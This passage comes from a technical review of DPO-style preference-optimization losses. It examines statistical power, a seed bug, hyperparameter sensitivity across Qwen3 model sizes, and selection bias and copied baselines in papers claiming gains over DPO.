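Li writes that five seeds give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, but the difference would have to be about 4.7 points at a threshold of 0.05 and about 8 points at the corrected threshold. These figures assume that both losses have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as DPO does here. A loss that was truly 3 points better than DPO would pass the corrected test less than one time in ten. Detecting a 1-point gain reliably would take about 160 runs of each loss.

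The 95 per cent confidence interval for ORPO's advantage over DPO runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, which suggests a real gain but doesn't prove one across 19 tests. Hinge scored 0.11 points above DPO, but its interval runs from about −3.3 to +3.5, so it could still be usefully better or worse. To show that a loss is equivalent to DPO, the whole interval would have to lie within a margin too small to matter in practice, say 2 points either way. Every interval in this study is too wide for that because of the variation in DPO's own results.

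The 20 losses are also clearly not all equally good, and this holds even when SimPO and AlphaPO, the two worst, are excluded. If the other 18 were equally good, random variation between seeds would give their averages a variance of about 1.1. The actual variance is 5.8, about five times as large, and chance alone would push this ratio above 1.8 only one time in 20. Some of these losses therefore do better than others at their preset settings on this task, but five seeds are too few to tell which ones beat DPO.

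Li's summary lists the effect of the loss function as about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. The 1-point figure is hard to reconcile with the 20-loss table, where the averages of these 18 losses span 8.1 points.

Adding DPO runs would have been the improvement that took the least compute. All 19 tests use the same five DPO runs, so the uncertainty in those runs affects every test. One run takes about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100, so fifteen more would have taken about five hours. If DPO's average and standard deviation had stayed the same, ORPO's lead would then have easily passed the corrected threshold.

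### The bug that made seeds identical

Li discovered after the first round of experiments that runs with different seeds had produced identical models. oxRL uses PyTorch's DistributedSampler to order the training examples. The sampler has its own seed, which defaults to zero, and Li's code never passed it the seed of the run. Every run therefore saw the same examples in the same order, and every run also started from the same pretrained weights. DPO scored exactly 51.18 with all three seeds. Li warns that the same default may have hidden seed variation in other studies.

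After fixing the code, Li retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three working seeds each:

| Method | With the bug | After the fix, average of three seeds | Range after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 54.36 | 53.90 to 55.19 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 52.01 to 52.54 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 48.90 to 53.22 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 48.22 to 49.58 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 36.85 to 41.09 |

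The order didn't change, but the single run had flattered DPO by 2.1 points and SimPO by 4.8.

It is less clear whether the bug affected the 100 runs behind the 20-loss comparison. Li writes that 12 of the 20 losses ended with exactly the same final loss value for all five seeds, and blames the sampler. Identical training would produce identical models and, if answers are generated deterministically, identical scores. But the table lists a non-zero standard deviation for all 20 losses, so the table and Li's statement cannot both describe the same runs.

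Li probably ran or reran the 100 models with working seeds and left an outdated sentence in the text. SimPO's average in the 20-loss table is 38.23, close to the 38.67 after the fix and far from the 43.44 with the bug. DPO's 49.76 is also closer to the fixed value. Li should clarify this in the paper, because without working seeds the t-tests would have no valid measure of chance variation.

### SimPO's preset

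SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is the study's only significant result, and a poor choice of β may explain much of it. Li writes that every variant ran at its published default settings, but the listed settings give SimPO β = 0.1. That is DPO's default and a twentieth of the lowest value Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO, and it makes SimPO's margin of γ = 0.5 very hard to reach.

A β this small also stops the loss from easing off. SimPO's training weight is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities. The table shows how the sigmoid responds as training separates the answers:

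| Difference per token | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | β = 2, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

At the recommended β, the push to separate the answers falls by two thirds once the model has separated them clearly, but at Li's β it stays almost constant. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts, so this could well damage a small model's math. AlphaPO, which builds on SimPO, was the second-worst loss, though Li's list doesn't include its settings.

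Of the 20 losses, the list covers only DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO in full. All four use a learning rate of 1e-6, and Li did not tune any variant. Li argues that tuning probably wouldn't change the conclusion because no variant won, even with a large estimated effect. But ORPO's large estimated effect is a reason to investigate further, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that tuning β changed some losses' scores by many points. Li's experiment supports the narrower conclusion that switching from DPO to another loss at its preset settings is unlikely to produce a large, dependable gain on this task.

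Li also calls Cal-DPO's training pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45. With β = 0.1, however, the targets in the published Cal-DPO formula are +5 and −5, so the loss starts at $25 + 25 + \log 2$, or 50.7. If Li's code uses that formula and that β, a final loss between 10 and 45 means that training was working.

### Losses under the wrong names

The paper's one-line descriptions of several variants do not match the losses that carry those names. oxRL's own list of algorithms contradicts them too:

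| Name | Description in Li's paper | Description in the framework's list |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Online DPO | DPO with an offset |
| AlphaPO | Preference loss with an alpha-divergence | SimPO with a reshaped reward |
| R-DPO | Robust divergence penalty | Penalty against exploiting length |
| EXO | Exponentiated gradient | Efficient exact optimization |
| DPOP | Preference-weighted optimization | DPO-Positive |
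| RobustDPO | Distributionally robust DPO | Loss that resists outliers |

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduced ODPO. Its loss requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by an amount that depends on how strongly the rater preferred it, so a harmful answer must lose by more than a slightly clumsy one. Online DPO, which has a separate entry in the framework's list, is a different method that generates new answers during training. The list's ODPO entry is slightly inaccurate in describing the offset as "learned", since Amini and colleagues set it from the strength of the preference. ODPO may have little information for setting the offset when each pair has only a better and a worse math solution, with no grade for how much better.

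The scores could still be valid despite the wrong descriptions, because the code may contain the right formulas. But a single author implemented all 51 algorithms, so anyone relying on ODPO's or EXO's ranking should first compare the loss code with the original paper.

The labels matter more for Li's claim that no type of modification systematically outperforms the others, which depends on classifying the losses correctly. The paper classifies ODPO, EXO and APO as data augmentation, although all three change the loss.

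Four of the six best losses have a term that supports the chosen answer's own probability. ORPO and CPO include an SFT term, Cal-DPO sets a target for the chosen answer's score, and DPOP guards against a fall in its probability. Plain SFT on GSM8K's reference solutions scored 54.4, higher than all 20 preference losses. In the SimPO paper, an SFT term also raised GSM8K accuracy, though it lowered the chat score. This grouping was chosen after the results were known, and none of the four differs significantly from DPO, so the pattern is a hypothesis for a new experiment.

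### Rankings that change with model size

Li also trained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO on Qwen models of other sizes. The scores are GSM8K accuracies, and those for the 1.5B model are the fixed-seed averages.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained chat model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
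| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7B, which Li calls a complete ranking inversion. SFT falls from first at 1.5B to last at 7B. If this result held up, comparisons on small models would be a poor guide to larger ones.

SimPO's first place at 7B depends on how the software reads answers. The table uses strict matching, which counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. Li also reports a flexible score that accepts other formats:

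| Method at 7B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible matching, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth of five. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points with strict matching, which is 26 problems or about 1.4 standard errors. DPO's lead with flexible matching is 4.0 points, or about 2.8 standard errors. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. Another explanation is that the SimPO model keeps writing after it gives its answer, which could lower its flexible score because flexible matching in this software normally takes the last number in the text.

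Li never repeated the 7B runs after fixing the seeds, so each of these scores amounts to a single run. Li fully trained the smaller models, but full training was too expensive at 7B, so Li used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. To check whether LoRA caused the inversion, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found almost no difference. Suspiciously, the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04 and 6.90, equal the original full-training scores to two decimals, so in each case both models solved exactly the same number of problems. That can happen by chance, but it would also happen if the two sets of results came partly from the same runs.

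Training also made the 3B model much worse at getting the answer right while it learned the format. With flexible matching, the untrained model scores 62.9, SFT 44.3, DPO 42.9 and SimPO 40.6. Most of this drop does not show in the strict scores. Li also gave the 1.5B and 7B models eight worked examples before each question and the 0.5B model none.

KTO, a pointwise loss, leads DPO by 2.1 points at 1.5B but trails it by 3.6 at 7B. This part of the 7B ranking agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that pointwise losses fell further behind on larger models, though their comparison didn't include KTO.

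### Harder problems and other subjects

Li tested five of the 1.5B models, including one trained with online reinforcement learning, on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Their scores had ranged from 38.7 to 58.0 on GSM8K, but on MATH they ranged only from 26.50 to 27.04, and SimPO moved from last to second. This 0.54-point spread is smaller than the standard error of a single MATH score, about 0.6 points, so the MATH scores don't reliably rank the models.

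Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model trained for. But all five models trained only on GSM8K problems, and on three general-knowledge and common-sense tests they stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model on average. The training seems to have changed little outside GSM8K, so the losses had little room to produce different results there. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 14B models on a broader set of worked math solutions, the scores from pairwise and pointwise losses differed by at least 3 points on 500 competition problems.

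*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison than Li's by number of runs. Li reports that it covered 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, about 200 per algorithm, with varied tasks, rewards and hyperparameters. Li also reports that it used a single model size, so it cannot show whether rankings change between a small model and a large one.

If scores in Li's 7B comparison vary between seeds as much as DPO's did at 1.5B, detecting a true 2-point difference between SimPO and DPO would take about 21 runs of each, even without correcting for multiple tests. At five and a half to six hours per run, the 42 runs would use about 240 GPU-hours, as much as Li's entire study.

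## One loss, many hyperparameters: the Qwen3 study

In several of the comparisons so far, the ranking of the losses seems to have depended on the hyperparameter grid. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hyperparameters alone can change a result, by training only plain DPO and varying only the learning rate and β.

### The design

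The main experiments use base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters from Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. Mahadik and colleagues ran SFT on each model and then trained it on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the dataset behind Olmo 3's DPO stage. One pass over the pairs in batches of 128 takes 2,031 updates.

Every model was trained with the same nine configurations, which combine learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Each Qwen3 size also had between one and nine additional configurations. The study repeated the shared nine on three Llama models (1B, 3B and 8B), and again on all five Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback's pairs instead of Dolci's. That makes 142 configurations, each trained with a single seed.

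The study used eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a simulated Elo rating. Two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, independently scored the same chat answers. The other seven benchmarks, which Mahadik and colleagues call static, are scored by software and cover science, math, common sense, truthfulness and following format instructions. Training and evaluation together took 11,849 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

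### A spread of 295 Elo points

Elo is a rating system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section on a different scale, since it equals $\sigma(0.00576\,(R_A - R_B))$.

At 4B, the best and worst of 16 configurations differ by about 295 points. The best configuration's chance of winning a comparison with the worst is therefore $1/(1 + 10^{-295/400})$, or 84.5 per cent. DPO gains 176 points over the SFT model, which gives it a 73.3 per cent chance of beating that model. The gap between the best and worst settings is thus larger than the gain from the whole DPO stage. Mahadik and colleagues also report that the worst configurations ended up below the SFT model. If the 176 points belong to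 the best configuration, as seems likely, the worst is 119 points below SFT and would beat it only a third of the time.

Taking 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds ratio puts the SimPO paper's win rates on the same Elo scale. SimPO then leads DPO by 75 points on Mistral-Base (21.5% versus 15.1%) and by 31 on Llama-3-Instruct (44.7% versus 40.3%). The conversion is rough because the judges and opponents differ, but the Elo spread across one DPO grid is about four to nine times SimPO's published lead over DPO.

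The 295 points separate the best and worst cells, though, and no sensible developer would choose the worst on purpose. The gap grows as a grid gets wider, and this grid reaches a learning rate of 8e-6, twice the highest in the shared nine. Random variation between training seeds also widens the range of the 16 single runs. The ratings come from JudgeArena, a tool that combines past human votes on other models with a judge's verdicts on the new one (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, *JudgeArena*, 2026). The 84.5 per cent is therefore predicted from the two models' ratings, not counted from wins between them.

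### Validation loss picks poor settings

The cheapest way to tune DPO is to hold back some preference pairs and keep the configuration with the lowest loss on them. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with 1,300 held-out pairs. They put the benchmarks on a common scale, averaged them, and measured the cost of a choice as its regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen configuration}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

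A regret of 0 means choosing the best configuration in the grid, and 1 means choosing the worst. Averaged over the five Qwen3 sizes, the configuration with the lowest validation loss had a regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the static ones and 0.53 on all eleven. Choosing at random would give an average regret of about 0.5 if the configurations were spread evenly between best and worst. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest validation loss was the worst one on the chat benchmarks.

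One reason is that β appears inside the loss. The pair from the first section, with a gap of 6, has a loss of 0.66 at β = 0.01 and 0.58 at β = 0.04, so identical models would get different losses at different values of β. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked learning rates separately within each β. The correlation with the benchmark ranking was then −0.67 at 0.6B, between 0.05 and 0.33 at the three middle sizes, and 0.67 at 14B, so β is not the whole explanation. Reward accuracy, the share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly, does not depend on the scale of β. It tracked the benchmarks almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes and hardly at all at the larger ones.

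Earlier trial runs for the Qwen3 study used a search algorithm to minimize validation loss directly, with 20 tries per model size. At 1.7B, the configuration it selected ranked 16th of 18 on the chat benchmarks. At 4B, the selected configuration ranked 16th of 19 on the chat benchmarks but first on the static benchmarks. Validation loss was a much better guide to static scores in those runs, which started from differently trained SFT models and covered a wider range of settings.

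Other studies have found similar failures. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied β on three 7B models and found that on Llama 2 the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened as logical reasoning got worse, with a correlation of −0.91. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that held-out loss was lowest near step 600 for three models, but two of them did best on actual tasks at step 1,396.

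Researchers comparing variants can therefore truthfully report that they tuned their DPO baseline and still have a poor one. If they tuned DPO by validation loss and their own loss by benchmark scores, only the second search was useful.

### Which benchmarks and judges agree

Mahadik and colleagues also asked whether configurations rank similarly across benchmarks. The table gives Spearman correlations between rankings. The first two columns are averages over all pairs of benchmarks in a group, and the last is the correlation between the two judges' overall chat rankings of the nine shared configurations.

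| Model | Chat benchmarks with each other | Static benchmarks with each other | Qwen judge with Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

Because the static benchmarks agree poorly with one another, an average over them depends heavily on which ones a paper includes. The poor agreement does not show that the benchmarks are bad, since a setting that helps with math may hurt common sense. The chat benchmarks agree better partly because the same judge scores all four.

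On Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2's ranking of the nine configurations correlated negatively with the rankings from the other three chat benchmarks (−0.17 to −0.42), which agreed almost perfectly with one another. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval 2's format, in which the judge answers with a single token, but they did not test this. Gorbatovski and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose each loss's best configuration on the same base model. Their judge and data were different, so the problem may not carry over, but a second chat benchmark would have been a useful check.

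The two judges agree closely at 1.7B and above but not at 0.6B, possibly because the answers there are too similar to tell apart. A comparison of variants on a model that small could depend on the choice of judge. Agreement is also weaker on single benchmarks than overall, at 0.45 for MT-Bench at 14B and 0.57 for Elo at 8B.

Two judges can also share a bias. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.17, but Lushtaku and colleagues scored only 0.2 when they labeled 200 prompts themselves. People disagree a lot about single answers, and averages over hundreds of prompts are more stable.

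### The best settings move with the model and the data

The learning rate that did best on the chat benchmarks fell by a factor of 20 between the smallest and the largest Qwen3 model.

| Model | Best learning rate, chat | Best learning rate, static |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8e-6 | 4e-6 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6 | 8e-6 |
| 4B | 4e-7 | 2e-6 |
| 8B | 4e-7 | 4e-6 |
| 14B | 4e-7 | 4e-6 |

Several of these values are at the edge of their grids, so the true optimum may be outside the range tested. Still, for the same model, the best learning rate tested can be a tenth as high for chat as for the static benchmarks.

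The ranking of the nine shared configurations on the chat benchmarks was similar at 0.6B and 1.7B, and similar among the three larger models, but it reversed between the two groups. Mahadik and colleagues found that the configuration that did best on all eleven benchmarks at 1.7B was almost the worst choice at 4B, with a regret of 0.997. The 0.6B winner did much better at 8B, with a regret of 0.29, so closeness in size did not predict how well a configuration transferred. The rankings for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were also partly reversed, with a correlation of −0.40.

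This suggests another possible explanation for Li's finding that SimPO ranked last on small Qwen models and first at 7B. Li did not tune the losses, and one preset may suit a 7B model but harm a 1.5B one. That alone could flip the ranking, even if the losses themselves scale the same way.

Changing the preference data had an equally large effect. The table shows the learning rate and β of the best of the nine configurations on all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using one dataset's best configuration on the other.

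| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's winner on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's winner on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine configurations for each dataset was the worst for the other. This may be partly due to dataset size, not just the content of the pairs. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass took 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for the other dataset, and a shorter run usually needs a higher learning rate to make the same progress.

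The best UltraFeedback settings also seem to contradict Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose best β for DPO on that dataset was 0.003 on an 8B Llama model. But they tried no learning rate above 1e-6, and they chose settings by AlpacaEval 2 alone. A high learning rate with a β large enough to restrain the model may give much the same result as a low learning rate with a β too small to restrain it much. If so, a β copied from another paper is of little use without the learning rate used with it.

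### Short runs are a better guide than borrowed settings

A developer who cannot reuse existing settings has to search for new ones, and Mahadik and colleagues found a way to do this with less compute. They scored checkpoints during training and compared the ranking of the configurations at each point with the final ranking. After 600 of the 2,031 updates, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 at 0.6B, 0.90 at 1.7B, 0.85 at 4B, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the configuration ranked first after 600 updates also ranked first at the end.

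If a developer trains all 18 of the 4B configurations for 30 per cent of a run and finishes only the best three, the search takes 5.4 + 2.1 = 7.5 full runs instead of 18. Scoring the checkpoints adds to this, and evaluation made up 29 per cent of the study's compute. Early rankings can also be unreliable. With UltraFeedback at 1.7B, the correlation between the early and final chat rankings was 0.08 after a fifth of training and 0.72 after three tenths.

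The method doesn't measure variation across training seeds, because the early checkpoint and the final model come from the same run. A configuration that leads early because of a lucky data order may keep its lead to the end of that run but would lose it in a second run with a different seed.

Mahadik and colleagues also simulated search algorithms on the logged results. Algorithms that learn from earlier tries did somewhat better than random picks when there was time for about 16 full runs, but none did better when there was time for only about two.

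### What a borrowed baseline can cost

The study shows that a DPO baseline with settings taken from another model or dataset can lose more performance than most variants are reported to gain. It compares no variants, so it cannot show that any published gain over DPO is false. How much a given paper's baseline lost depends on which settings it reused and how well they suited its model and data.

The usual default is β = 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of its training service, recommends starting there, with a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-5. The main Qwen3 grids stop at 0.04, or 0.08 at 4B, so they don't test this default. On Dolci's pairs, the lowest β, 0.01, scored best at every model size when all benchmarks were counted, which suggests that 0.1 would do badly there. But *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026)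 trained an 8B model on legal preference pairs and reached 73.7 per cent accuracy at β = 0.1, compared with 70.1 at β = 0.01. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which trained a small model to detect paraphrases, neither the learning rate nor β made much difference.

In a milder case of borrowing, *AlphaPO* took the β and learning rate for its DPO baseline from the SimPO team's repository, so those values had at least come from a search. It then tuned its own loss further, starting from SimPO's best settings, but did no further tuning for DPO.

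Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *GAW-PO*, which proposes a DPO variant that weakens the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer that also support the chosen one. They trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 of the Dolci pairs and report an average score over 11 benchmarks of 41.99 for GAW-PO and 41.02 for DPO. The baselines used settings from their original papers or code, with a few deviations, while GAW-PO used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-5.

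They then trained both losses at a learning rate of 1e-5 and tried seven values of β. At the larger values the two behaved similarly. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and collapsed at the lowest values. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 at β = 0.002, above DPO's best score in the sweep. Lowering β raised GAW-PO's score by 5.8 points, six times its headline lead over DPO.

On this evidence, GAW-PO beats a DPO baseline with a tuned β. But the sweep held the learning rate at 1e-5, higher than any in the main Qwen3 grids. The best DPO configuration for Qwen3-8B on Dolci's pairs used a learning rate of 1e-6 and β = 0.01, and DPO was already failing at that β in the GAW-PO sweep. Tuning the learning rate and β together might have produced a better DPO model, and perhaps a better GAW-PO model too.

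Tuning a DPO variant does not always make it better than DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried four pairs of β and γ for SimPO, each with two dataset sizes, but SimPO still averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks, against 63.4 for DPO.

Ahrabian and colleagues searched both settings for each of their three losses, but they did not test how a baseline with borrowed settings would have changed the result. A direct test would compare three models trained from the same SFT model on the same dataset: DPO at borrowed settings, DPO after a joint search over learning rate and β, and the variant after an equally large search. The variant's lead over the first minus its lead over the second is the part of the gain that comes from not tuning the baseline. Each configuration would need several seeds, and the researchers would have to choose settings on different prompts from those used for the reported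 results.

Such a test would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, less than a seventh of what Mahadik and colleagues used, if the variant takes as much compute to train as DPO. The nine UltraFeedback configurations at 8B took 255 GPU-hours to train and evaluate, or about 28 each. The test would need nine configurations of DPO, nine of one variant, and DPO at its default, each run with three seeds, for a total of 57 runs.

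## Why papers kept reporting gains, and what would change that

Researchers can report a gain without a better loss by running the DPO baseline with borrowed settings, tuning their own loss more than the baseline, choosing their loss's settings by the score they then publish, training each loss with a single seed, or copying the baseline's scores from an earlier paper. None of this requires bad faith, since a team that proposes a loss has much more reason to keep tuning it until it works than to keep tuning DPO.

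### The best of 24 tries against the best of 5

Suppose that a new loss and DPO are equally good, and that every configuration of both has the same true score. Each measured score also contains a chance error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A researcher who tries $n$ configurations and reports the highest score will on average report $1.5\,m_n$ points too much, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

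$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability.

| Configurations tried | $m_n$ | Average excess in the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 3.3 |
| 192 | 2.73 | 4.1 |

Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and five values of β for DPO. The best of 24 tries beats the best of five by about 1.2 points on average, even when neither loss is better. With only one DPO run, at default settings, the lead grows to 2.9 points.

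If two losses are equally good and one gets 24 tries while the other gets 5, each of the 29 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The loss with 24 tries therefore comes out ahead 83 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the noise. In a paper with four independent set-ups, it would lead in all four 47 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if the budgets were equal.

An error of 1.5 points is realistic for AlpacaEval 2. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points for the raw win rates of its Llama models. Those errors include variation from the choice of benchmark prompts, which affects all configurations alike and so contributes little to this selection effect. But they leave out variation from the training seed, which moved scores by about 2 points in Li's math experiments.

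The grids that Jang and colleagues list for their baselines give a realistic example of the effect's size. The variant α-DPO had 96 configurations, counting four learning rates, and DPO had 12. By luck alone, the best of 96 would score about 1.3 points above the best of 12. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the SimPO team's original data, α-DPO leads DPO by 1.2 points in LC win rate, 40.2 to 39.0. In the other three set-ups, it leads by 2.0 to 7.0 points, so choosing from more configurations cannot explain all of its gains.

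In practice, configurations differ in quality, so a larger grid also finds settings that really are better. If the true scores in a grid have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise in the measured scores has a standard deviation of 1.5, then on average a share $s^2/(s^2 + 1.5^2)$ of the winner's lead over the grid's average is real. That share is half when $s$ is 1.5 and 80 per cent when $s$ is 3. Researchers can find out how much of the lead is real by retraining the winning configuration with a new seed and scoring it on new prompts, but few papers do this.

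Publication adds another selection step. If two equally good losses each get one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Half of all variants that are only as good as DPO would then beat it, by 1.7 points on average, and most of the losing half would go unpublished. Among 20 such variants, the luckiest would lead DPO by about 4 points.

### How three recent papers made their comparisons

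The table below compares how three papers from 2025 and 2026 treated DPO and their own loss.

| | AlphaPO (2025) | SimPER (2025) | IRPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO baseline | Settings from the SimPO team's repository | Scores identical to the SimPO paper's | New scores |
| Search for DPO | None of its own | 12 configurations listed | 12 configurations listed |
| Search for the new loss | Further tuning from SimPO's best settings | 4 learning rates | 12 configurations for each of two versions |
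| Claimed gain over DPO | 15 to 50 per cent, relative | 7.0 to 11.0 points | Up to 15.4 points |

AlphaPO includes SimPO as a special case. AlphaPO scores an answer as $\beta(1 - p^{-\alpha})/\alpha$, where $p = e^{\ell/n}$ is the exponential of the answer's average log-probability. As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. A search over α that includes values near zero can therefore hardly do worse than SimPO on the benchmark used for tuning, even if α is useless.

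*AlphaPO* reports a gain over SimPO of 7 to 10 per cent on two models. The SimPO paper gives those models LC win rates of 32.1 and 44.7, so the gain would be about 2 to 4.5 points if the SimPO baselines scored about the same. On a third model, Gemma 2, *AlphaPO* claims only to remain competitive. It also reports that researchers tuning SimPO choose the final model by its win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, so the usual procedure selects on the same score that appears in the results table.

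*SimPER* states that every baseline was tuned thoroughly, and it lists the grids. But all 20 of its length-controlled win rates for the starting model, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO across the four set-ups match the SimPO paper's to the decimal. It also repeats the apparent row mix-up in the SimPO paper's main table, with the same raw win rate of 8.1 for CPO on Llama-3-Base and 13.7, probably CPO's score, next to SLiC-HF.

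The SimPER team almost certainly copied the 20 baseline scores, because new training runs could not reproduce such noisy scores exactly. Copying does not make the baselines weak, since the SimPO team had tuned them, but the old and new models may have been evaluated under different conditions. For example, later versions of the AlpacaEval software changed the evaluation, and such a change would affect every SimPER score but none of the baselines.

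SimPER's results on other skills contain another sign of a copying error. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO and SimPO have identical scores on four of the ten benchmarks, including 35.25 on GSM8K and 66.89 on ARC, a set of science questions. Two separately trained models would almost never match like this.

IRPO resembles SimPO but replaces the fixed margin γ with a margin for each pair, estimated by a second model that learns to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Jang and colleagues did produce new scores for DPO, and tried as many configurations for it as for each version of IRPO. Their headline gain of 15.4 points is in raw win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where IRPO's answers average 3,476 characters and DPO's 1,721. The gain in length-controlled (LC) win rate is 2.7 points.

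The paper also reports Arena-Hard win rates after controlling for style, and on that measure DPO matches or beats both versions of IRPO in three of the four set-ups. The claim that IRPO consistently outperforms DPO and other losses with equally few hyperparameters therefore holds for only some of the paper's metrics.

Neither the SimPER paper nor the IRPO paper reports repeated training runs. Each gives one score per method and set-up.

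### SimPER's lead when another team tested it

Jang and colleagues used SimPER as one of their baselines in three of the SimPER team's set-ups. Each cell gives a length-controlled (LC) win rate.

| Set-up | DPO, SimPER paper | SimPER, SimPER paper | DPO, IRPO paper | SimPER, IRPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 22.4 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
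| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 48.5 | 39.0 | 37.2 |

SimPER led DPO by 7.3 to 11.0 points in its own paper but trails it by 0.9 to 1.9 points here. DPO's scores barely changed, while SimPER's fell by 9 to 13 points. In a fourth set-up, where ArmoRM labeled the pairs, SimPER trails DPO by 4.8 points.

SimPER was tuned over 4 configurations and DPO over 12, so uneven tuning cannot explain SimPER's original lead. The copied baselines may have been evaluated differently from the new models, or Jang and colleagues, who were promoting a competing loss, could have run SimPER poorly. But they had just as much reason to make SimPO look bad, and their SimPO scores were within 1.2 points of those in its own paper. Scoring the SimPER team's original models and a DPO model with the same judge and software would settle the question.

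SimPO's lead over DPO held up in the IRPO paper, at 4.1 to 7.4 points across the four set-ups, but this may be weaker confirmation than it looks. On Mistral-Instruct, the answers from DPO, R-DPO, ORPO, CPO and SimPO are all 4 to 6 per cent shorter than in the SimPO paper. It would explain such a uniform shift if Jang and colleagues had generated new answers from the SimPO team's released models instead of training their own. In that case, they would have confirmed the scoring but not the training.

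### The same pattern in other fields

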